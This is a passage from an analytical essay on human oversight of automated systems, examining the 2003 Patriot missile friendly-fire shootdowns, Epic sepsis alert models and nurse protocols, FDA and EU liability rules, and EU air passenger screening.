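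In a minute, the crew might have been able to call through the neighbouring battery. They could also have simply waited. The Board found that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so the shortage of time was partly a result of doctrine.

Waiting was risky because a real missile would have kept coming. Whether it was worth the risk depended on how likely the symbol was to be correct. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, gave figures that help in judging this in its report on Patriot's performance in Iraq. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, and about 60 Patriot batteries were in the area. Multiplying the two gives roughly 2.5 million possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. Even a rate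 of one launch per million encounters would be expected to produce two or three launches at friendly aircraft, and two occurred.

The system hardly ever took a friend for an enemy, but a crew looking at a threat symbol needs to know how often such symbols are right. Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of these engagements were mistakes. That figure is too favourable to the symbol that the Tornado's attackers saw, which labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile. All nine enemy missiles were ballistic missiles, so their destruction was no evidence that this label was reliable. The figure also leaves out any false symbols that crews noticed in time.

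### The Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that batteries therefore put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when neighbouring Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to ready their launchers. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The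 first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight. It was searching for a missile but found and hit a Navy F/A-18 returning to an aircraft carrier, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

The standby rule was supposed to add a human decision. But with the launchers on standby and the system in automatic mode, an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire, and the director gave it without foreseeing that. The operators at Three Mile Island also misjudged a command's result, in their case by assuming that the command had been carried out. In both cases, the difference between what was ordered and what happened was harmless until something else went wrong.

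Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often.

### Crews trained to trust the system

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. That record matters in judging the crews because it gave them some basis for trusting the system.

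The Board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The first was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly". It had also done so in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. The second was that air-defence systems did not share data in the way planners tended to assume, which could leave a battery very much alone. The third was Patriot's operating philosophy, including its displays and software. Patriot was largely automatic, and its crews were trained to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

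Hawley is less hopeful about operators and considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He led the Army's study of how operators could stay alert, after a general asked him about "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He answered that people are very poor at this kind of work. Someone who only monitors a machine loses track of the wider situation and is slow to take over when the machine fails.

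He also argues that the Army made matters worse after 1991 by reducing its crews' experience and training, leaving mostly rote drills. This helps explain why the British inquiry called the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, while a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database called them inexperienced. A crew can complete all the training its army requires and still be unprepared if the course covers generic threats but not false alarms.

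Hawley is not a neutral witness. He had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he says an Army investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything. But both official inquiries found that the Army had taught crews to trust the system, which supports his main claim.

*Machine Failing* looks further back, to how the Army bought the software. Raytheon, the main contractor, won a contract in 1985 to modernise it and developed it in a fixed sequence that left testing with users until near the end, when major changes were too expensive. The Army fielded an early interface that, as Hawley recalls, was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could have changed its settings. *Machine Failing* also doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference in 2003, because they would still have had very little time to overrule a classification and very little information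 to go on. That is a fair objection to the Defense Science Board's remedy if an army adds operator control without improving the displays.

### Who answered for the deaths

The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence. US Central Command reached the same conclusion, according to the American military news report *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. In its summary, the Ministry of Defence faults the rules, the criteria and the training, but does not name anyone who wrote or approved them, and does not mention Raytheon.

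The omission of the contractor is part of a pattern. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *Machine Failing* found that the Pentagon's report on the disaster refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never to the company that developed the ship's combat system.

In the F/A-18 case, an Army board came closer to blaming a person. It recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after the launch, because it believed there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and obvious hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He does not say whether the director was reprimanded. The recommendation is a fair example of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the director had not designed the automatic mode or created the false track.

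However, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a summary of the military investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary gave no details, so it is hard to tell whether the breach was serious or minor. The findings took more than 20 months to appear because the head of Central Command had asked for a review. A spokeswoman said she did not know the review's outcome, according to another press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

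The most immediate change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force removed the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. He admits that the restrictions were often impractical, because a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can obtain permission. The Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but did not make the training much longer. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

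### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when she wrote about Patriot, thinks such interfaces have a deeper problem than confusing displays, because an interface can also act as a *moral buffer* that lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do.

Part of her argument concerns distance from the victim. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. In her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35 per cent when the victim was out of sight and contact. A screen that shows a distant person as a symbol may have a similar effect.

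People also tend to treat computers as agents. Cummings cites interviews in which 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. An operator who thinks the machine made the decision may feel less answerable for it, and so may check it less carefully. Cummings gives the example of a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. A doctor using it might feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support.

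The argument is plausible, but the Patriot incidents are weak evidence for it. Cummings uses them mainly to illustrate poor displays and presents nothing about what the operators felt. The operators were also in an unusual moral position, because they believed they were shooting at an incoming missile in self-defence, with nobody inside it, and so had no victim to feel distant from. The display did separate them from the people they killed, but by giving them a false belief that would have misled the most conscientious officer just as easily.

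Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because individuals take less responsibility for a task when they share it. After 2003, however, the Army and Air Force required more people to approve a launch. More approvers may catch more mistakes, but if Cummings is right, each may look less carefully.

### Relying on a tested system

A commander could reply to Cummings that relying on a machine is sometimes the responsible choice. No crew can calculate by hand how to intercept a ballistic missile, and a test programme can cover far more cases than one officer could assess in a minute. An operator who distrusts a system that is usually right will also get people killed. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation and that crews who interfere too much could be overwhelmed.

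*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* offers a more general defence, treating judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions use up. Its example is a commander who can handle the threats she faces but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She may reasonably hand a narrow task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system so that she keeps enough judgement for everything else. But she should first look for a more predictable system or a colleague with time to spare, and she needs at least a basic understanding of the mistakes the system might make. She also remains responsible for having handed over the task.

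Patriot did not meet that last condition of understanding. *Machine Failing* reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training. The crew could reasonably rely on a system that their superiors had told them to trust. The people who knew the test results do not have that defence, because they could have tightened the criteria or at least warned the crews. Tests also justify relying on a system only in conditions like those tested, so Patriot, which was built for heavy missile attacks, needed separate testing in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

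### Opacity with and without a human decision

*Practical Judgment* also argues that opacity becomes more dangerous when a system can act by itself. In its example, software alerts security services to a threat, and a guard can look at the video and see that the supposed attacker is unarmed. If the same software controls a weapon that selects and engages its own targets, nobody can make that check before it attacks. Users also can't easily limit the weapon beforehand, because they don't know which mistakes to guard against, and they can't call it back once it is out of contact.

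The two shootdowns are a rough test of this argument, because people played different parts in them. The loss of the F/A-18 supports it. The director had not decided to fire, and requiring a separate launch order would have given at least one more chance to question the track. The Tornado is a harder case for the paper, because the British inquiry describes a crew who had time to make a decision and made it. They had nothing like the guard's video to give them evidence independent of the classification.

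The comparison is limited because *Practical Judgment* is about machine learning, whereas Patriot applied criteria that engineers had written and could have read out. For the crew, though, the practical effect was much the same, because they could not examine those criteria in the minute they had. The paper also concedes that a person who is involved may not be able to intervene. Given that concession, its distinction is consistent with the Patriot record, but only in the weaker form that a human decision makes an opaque system safer to the extent that the human has independent evidence and time to use it.

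American policy has long called for human control without specifying how much evidence or time that requires. Hawley writes that systems such as Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a requirement of "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met if somebody was at the console, a test that the battery that shot down the Tornado would have passed. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much the same question open.

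## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A nurse who receives a sepsis alert can examine the patient, whereas the Patriot crews had little more than a symbol on a screen. She usually has minutes or hours to respond and can ask a doctor. But a hospital can make it hard for her to act on what she finds.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that it damages the patient's organs. Its early signs, such as a fast pulse and confusion, have many other causes, so staff often can't be sure until later. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites a federal estimate that one in three patients who die in a hospital has sepsis. Research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. Many hospitals therefore run software that checks every patient's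 record for signs that staff may have missed.

### From patient record to score

The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used tools in the United States, comes from Epic Systems, which sells the patient-record software that many hospitals use. The model takes its data from those patient records. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the data used by the first version, released in 2018, included demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data. The second version, from 2022, uses age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medicines, procedures and the assessments that nurses enter.

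Every 15 minutes the model computes a score between 0 and 100 for each patient, and the system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Staff may see the score beside the patient's name, a colour that changes from yellow to red, or a message that interrupts other work, depending on how the hospital has set up its screens. Some displays also list the factors that raised the score most.

Such a list is easy to produce for the first version, which was a *logistic regression*. This type of model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results to a starting value to get a sum, *s*, and converts *s* into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −4, a risk of about 2 per cent. A pulse of 118 adds 0.9, a high white blood cell count adds 0.8, and an order for antibiotics adds 1.1. The sum is then −1.2 and the risk about 23 per cent.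 The screen shows a score of 23 and the three factors, with the antibiotic order at the top.

This list accurately shows why the score is 23, but not why the white cell count is high, which in a patient with leukaemia may be caused by the cancer itself. The list also leaves out anything nobody recorded, such as the patient's walk to the bathroom just before the pulse reading. It also doesn't show how often a score of 23 means sepsis on this ward, which the nurse would need to know to weigh the alert against her own examination.

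The antibiotic order at the top of this list is also circular, because a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. Without the order, the risk would have been 9 per cent. If the threshold is 15, there would have been no alert without the order, and the nurse receives the doctor's suspicion as if it were new evidence. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem, because the missing IFF reply was already part of the reason for the symbol on their screen. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that this may have contributed to its poor performance.

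The second version uses many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. The effect of a fast pulse now depends on the patient's other readings. Software therefore has to estimate how much each factor contributed, and different methods can produce different lists of factors for the same patient.

### The first Epic model at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known independent test of the first version. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 per cent.

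At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18 per cent of the total. Sepsis occurred in 843 of them, so about 12 per cent of the flags were correct. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds of the total. Most of the patients it correctly flagged had received antibiotics promptly anyway. Only 183 had not, or about one for every 38 stays flagged.

The researchers also measured how well the score ranked patients, regardless of the alert threshold. They used the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

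Epic and the researchers had tested the model differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that doctors have already noticed the problem. The Michigan team excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis.

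### TREWS and the speed of response

Adams and colleagues (2022) reported much better results with another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, the difference was 3.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent.

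Every patient in this comparison had an alert, and the two groups, which were not randomised, differed in how fast somebody confirmed it. Sepsis that is easy to recognise probably gets a quick confirmation, and it may also be easier to treat. A ward too busy to answer an alert within three hours may be slow with everything else too. The researchers could adjust for differences that appeared in the records, but not for how obvious a case looked at the bedside. The bias could also run the other way, if staff hurried to the sickest patients. The result is good evidence that prompt responses and better outcomes go together, but it can't show how many of these patients would have died without TREWS.

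Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a small randomised test of the first Epic model in an emergency department in Cleveland. They randomly assigned about 600 patients to normal care with the alert hidden, or to normal care plus a visible flag and a message to the department's pharmacist. The second group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the first, and spent slightly more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital.

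The model performed badly at Michigan but seems to have helped in the Cleveland trial, where a pharmacist was ready to act on its alerts. The trial can't separate the alerts' effect from the pharmacist's, but it is a good reason not to judge an alert by its accuracy alone.

### The versions now in use

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its model by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Hospitals choose their own thresholds, so the researchers compared the sites using the score that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each one.

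| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

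The new model beat the old one at every site. At the same 60 per cent, between 7 and 14 per cent of the old model's flagged visits involved sepsis, roughly half the new model's share. But a score of 20 is well below the study's threshold at Emory and well above it at Michigan, partly because each hospital had adjusted the model to its own past patients. A nurse who moves from Emory to Michigan can't tell this from the score itself.

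The fourth row of the table probably matters more to the nurse than the third, because the nurse has to decide what to do tonight. A count by visits treats a flag as correct if the patient develops sepsis later in the stay, perhaps days afterwards. When an alert counted as true only if sepsis developed within 12 hours, there were 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. With a four-hour limit, there were 24 to 69. The researchers estimated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

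*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, found that at a threshold of 25, about 14.5 per cent of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4 per cent of individual predictions above the threshold were correct. That is roughly 24 false alerts for each true one, a rate the researchers thought a hospital probably could not sustain.

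The last row of the table shows a different weakness. Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores if the patient's blood count isn't available, because those scores vary too much. The four-site study therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the share of cases caught there falls from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent. A nurse who sees no alert for a newly arrived patient may be reassured, even though the model doesn't have the blood result yet.

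The figures may also be somewhat too favourable. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture, a laboratory test for infection, and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore be counted as correct because of the care it prompted. The researchers acknowledge this, but they found that the sepsis rate at each site had not changed after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. They did not test whether the model saved lives.

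### Protocols and the nurse's judgement

Many hospitals have a protocol that specifies what staff must do after a sepsis alert, such as drawing blood or giving fluids. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, described a case to the Associated Press in 2025. The computer had flagged a new patient, and the protocol required a large dose of intravenous fluid immediately. Hart noticed that the patient was on dialysis, which meant her kidneys could not clear that much fluid. His supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, and the patient got a slow infusion instead only because a doctor stepped in.

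The alert was opaque, but Hart still found the decisive fact within minutes. The main problem was that he lacked the authority to act on it.

In 2023, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, told the *Wall Street Journal* about a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She believed the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can affect the white cell count much as an infection does, but she drew blood as the rules required. She could override an alert with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she was wrong.

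A survey of 1,042 nurses that year by National Nurses United, an American union, suggests such conflicts are fairly common. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were not in a patient's best interest. Of those, 17 per cent could override it themselves, 34 per cent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 per cent could not override it at all. The union campaigns against such systems, and the question covered staffing software as well as alerts, so these figures are at best a rough guide to sepsis alerts.

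Nurses also have a personal reason to comply. If a nurse follows a false alert, the patient has an unnecessary blood test and probably nobody looks into it, but if she overrides a true one, the record will show the alert, the time and her name. Even a nurse who knows most alerts are false may therefore decide that complying is safer for her, whatever is best for the patient.

Hospitals have a reasonable case for their protocols. Staff do miss sepsis, and nurses who are new or have too many patients are the most likely to miss it, so a rule that depends on their judgement fails when it is most needed. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which issues international treatment guidelines, strongly recommends screening hospital patients for sepsis. In the 2026 study, the model flagged the cases it caught a median of between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Boussina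 and colleagues (2024) found that mortality among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after a hospital system in San Diego introduced a different model. That before-and-after comparison was not randomised either, but it suggests that acting on such alerts may save lives.

Hospitals also face outside pressure. The University of Michigan notes that federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates, and a protocol that every nurse must follow is easier to defend to an inspector than hundreds of individual judgements.

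These arguments support requiring a nurse to examine the patient promptly after every alert. They give much weaker support for requiring her to treat the patient before anyone has done an examination, or after an examination has found a reason not to. Wong and colleagues recommend bedside checks by nurses and short team meetings to separate true alerts from false ones. Such checks take time, and at 20 or 30 alerts per case a hospital would need enough staff to do them properly.

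### When an update changes the alert

The four health systems in the 2026 study had all used the first Epic model before switching to the second, and they changed nothing else about how staff worked with the alerts. This made the two models easier to compare. But a nurse who had learned over several years how far to trust the old alerts now received alerts from a model with different inputs and a different error rate. Because the new alerts were more accurate, the main danger was that she would continue to doubt them too much.

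*Update Opacity*, the source of the earlier registrar example, uses the philosopher Joshua Hatherley's definition of update opacity. It occurs when expert users can't tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Explaining only the new output doesn't solve this, because users also need to know what has changed since they learned to use the system.

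The paper describes how the registrar's triage system changed. New software on a hospital network's CT scanners slightly alters the images, so the supplier retrains its stroke model on recent cases. Overall accuracy rises slightly, and no regulator would object. But the model now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases switch more often than before.

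*Update Opacity* proposes a rule for choosing which updates to tell staff about, because if they were told about every one, they could miss the important ones. The supplier measures the system on several scales, such as accuracy and stability, when the hospital first installs it. After each update, the supplier repeats the measurements and computes their difference, Δ, from the original ones. If Δ exceeds a threshold, ε, the system must notify its users. In the stroke example, a banner on the triage screen gives the date of the update and warns that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. The clinician can tap it for details, and auditors get a fuller record.

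In an invented example, overall accuracy rises from 0.86 to 0.88, and the share of patients over 75 whom the model recommends for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.42. If Δ is the sum of these changes, it is 0.14, which exceeds an ε of 0.10, so the banner appears. If the supplier measures only overall accuracy, Δ is 0.02, no banner appears, and staff are not told of either change. Like alarm suppression, the proposal therefore depends on someone choosing the right measurements in advance.

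Another problem is that the rule compares each update only with the system as first installed, while staff are used to the version they have been using lately. If the supplier withdraws an update after six months and restores the original, Δ returns to zero and no banner appears, even though the alerts have just changed for staff. Also comparing each version with the previous one would fix this.

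The proposal would help settle who is responsible after an accident. The supplier would have to show that it gave notice of the change, or justify its decision that the change was too small to mention. The hospital would have to show that it received the notice and passed it on. The registrar in the example could then point to a missing notice.

### The American rule on independent review

In the United States, whether a professional can check the basis of an alert also affects whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

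1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

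The first condition excludes software that interprets a continuous stream of readings, such as the oxygen monitor described earlier. But the FDA does not generally treat occasional measurements, such as routine vital signs, as a pattern. A sepsis model that uses only ordinary entries in the patient record might therefore meet the first condition, and its status would then depend on the others.

In 2022 the FDA added to the third condition a requirement that exempt software not be "intended to support time-critical decision-making", as JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains. A sepsis alert meant for urgent use therefore counted as a device even if it showed all its reasoning.

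The FDA revised this on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance on 29 January. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) explains that the agency removed most of the automatic exclusion and made time pressure a factor under the fourth condition. The agency reasoned that a professional with too little time to consider other information is more likely to succumb to automation bias. A nurse can't independently review an explanation that she has no time to read. The agency also relaxed its demands on the explanation, and now accepts a summary of the software's general approach if the intended user can understand the basis of the recommendation from it.

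The FDA's 2026 revision of its guidance on clinical decision support software probably makes little difference to sepsis alerts. In one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as weight and smoking. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. CITI Program, which provides training in research rules, reports that the revised guidance still lists time-critical sepsis alarms among device functions. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

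Another law firm, Cooley, objects to the FDA's reasoning in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It points out that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the agency's only evidence for automation bias is a 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. The article was by Mary Cummings, whose argument about moral buffers drew on the Patriot shootdowns. Cooley is right that this is thin support for a rule about hospitals. Clinicians, unlike pilots, can examine the patient, and a nurse who gets 25 false alerts for each true one may be more likely to ignore the next alert than to obey it. But the FDA's underlying point, that people check less when they have less time, hardly depends on that article. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency issued the revision without inviting public comment, so nurses and hospitals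 had no formal chance to supply better evidence.

The independent-review condition doesn't guarantee that a nurse will see the basis of an alert. Software that fails the condition counts as a device, and the FDA may then have to assess whether it is safe and effective. That assessment may protect patients, but it happens long before the alert appears and doesn't necessarily require the software to show the nurse its reasons. The guidance is also non-binding. The FDA did not authorise its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, until April 2024, about six years after the first Epic model came out.

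### Jurors and the overridden alert

Some experimental evidence supports a nurse's fear of the consequences of overriding an alert, although it comes from radiology. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. The researchers varied what they told jurors about an AI system that had examined the same scan.

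In each case, the radiologist made the same mistake on the same scan, whether or not AI was involved. In the brain-bleed case, about 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50 per cent when the AI also missed the bleed, and 73 per cent when the AI found it and the radiologist disagreed. The lung-cancer case followed the same pattern, with about 65 per cent siding with the patient without AI, 64 per cent when the AI also missed the cancer, and 79 per cent when the AI found it.

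Some jurors also learned how often the AI was wrong. In the brain-bleed case, telling them what share of the AI's positive findings were false reduced support for the patient from 73 to 49 per cent, which eliminated the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how rarely it did so reduced support from 50 to 34 per cent. The effects were smaller and less certain in the lung-cancer case.

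The share of false positives is 100 per cent minus the positive predictive value. The figure a nurse needs to judge an alert may therefore also be her best defence if she overrides it, and a display that omits it could make both harder. Unlike jurors in a real trial, those in the experiment read a short summary and did not deliberate. They were also judging a doctor trained to interpret scans, whereas a nurse may have had a protocol that told her what to do. Jurors might judge her more harshly for breaking the protocol, or more leniently because she had less freedom to decide.

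### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for an injured patient to claim against the company that made the software. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. As under the old directive from 1985, the patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, which the old one left unclear. It covers software running in the hospital or on a server elsewhere, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

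The directive also helps patients with proof, which *Liability regimes in the age of AI* identified as one of the main obstacles. Once a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the patient shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

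Another provision prevents the manufacturer from reducing what it owes the patient by arguing that someone else, such as the nurse who received the alert, contributed to the harm, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. A further provision normally lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the cause was an update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. An update like the one in the stroke example could therefore expose the manufacturer to a claim years after the hospital bought the system.

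A manufacturer is still not liable for every wrong alert. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and no one can expect a sepsis model to be right every time. A patient might have a better argument about the display, because courts must consider a product's presentation and design under the directive. If the system detected that a patient's blood count was missing but did not show this to the nurse, a court could treat that omission as part of the defect.

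The directive may also make some hospitals liable as manufacturers, because it treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as the manufacturer of the modified version. All four health systems in the 2026 study had adjusted Epic's model to their own patients before using it. Epic designed the model to allow this, which suggests that such adjustments would be within its control. A hospital that rebuilt the model without Epic's involvement would be more likely to be treated as the manufacturer.

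## Automated screening of air passengers in the European Union

An officer who screens air passengers works only from a booking, whereas a clinician can examine the patient. From that booking, the officer has to decide whether the border police should look into someone who may not have left for the airport yet. The officer has more time than a Patriot crew, because airlines send the data between 24 and 48 hours before departure. European Union law requires a person to review every alert, and the EU's highest court has ruled on what that review must involve.

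### From booking to hit

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a *passenger name record* (PNR), which may contain the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, means of payment, seat and baggage. Airlines collect this information for their own business, and nobody verifies it. A directive adopted in 2016 requires airlines to send the records for flights into and out of the EU to a *passenger information unit*, an office that each participating country sets up to receive and screen them. Every EU country except Denmark takes part. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive's first two years, describes two methods of screening passengers before they travel.

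The first method compares the record with databases of wanted people and objects. These include national watch lists, Interpol's list of stolen and lost travel documents, and the Schengen Information System, through which European police forces share alerts. The result is a *hit* if, for example, a passenger has the same name as somebody on a watch list.

The second method compares the record with preset criteria, also called targeting rules, which describe a type of journey. Officers write these rules using past investigations and old passenger records. One example in the review is a passenger who bought a last-minute ticket in cash for a route that drug traffickers often use. Other warning signs are baggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay, or a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose. This method can find people unknown to the police, and it produces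 a kind of anomaly flag.

Missing data weakens both methods. In some countries, travel agencies and tour operators make as many as half of all flight reservations, and they often give the airline little more than a name because they fear the airline will poach their customers. A rule about cash payments can't match a booking that doesn't show how the passenger paid.

### Before the border police act

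A hit goes first to an officer in the passenger information unit, who must confirm or discard it. For a database hit, the officer mainly checks whether the passenger is the person on the list. The passport details that airlines collect at check-in may help, though they arrive later than the booking data.

A hit from a targeting rule is harder to review because there is no identity to confirm. The officer must judge whether the journey is suspicious, and most of the available evidence is the booking that triggered the rule. The officer therefore needs information the rule did not use, such as earlier trips. In one of the European Commission's examples, a rule flagged a passenger as possibly travelling to a terrorist training camp. The passenger's travel history showed many earlier visits to the same place and attempts to conceal the destination, and investigators later confirmed links to a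 violent extremist group.

If the officer confirms the hit, the unit passes it to the police, customs or another authority on an official list. That authority then decides for itself, under national law, whether to act, for example by arresting a fugitive at the gate or searching a suitcase. It must not make a decision that seriously affects the passenger based solely on the automated result.

The officers who review hits often don't find out what came of them. Staff in several countries told the European Commission that the police gave them little feedback. The police cited confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations, and in one country they thought that reporting back would be an unlawful use of personal data. Officers who never learn whether hits were right can't tell from experience which rules deserve attention.

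### One million passengers

The European Commission published two percentages for each year, the share of passengers whom the software matched and the share whom the units passed on after human review. In 2018 these were 0.25 and 0.04 per cent, and in 2019 they were 0.59 and 0.11 per cent. For one million passengers, that gives:

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
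| Passed on after human review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Dropped by the reviewer | 2,100 | 4,800 |
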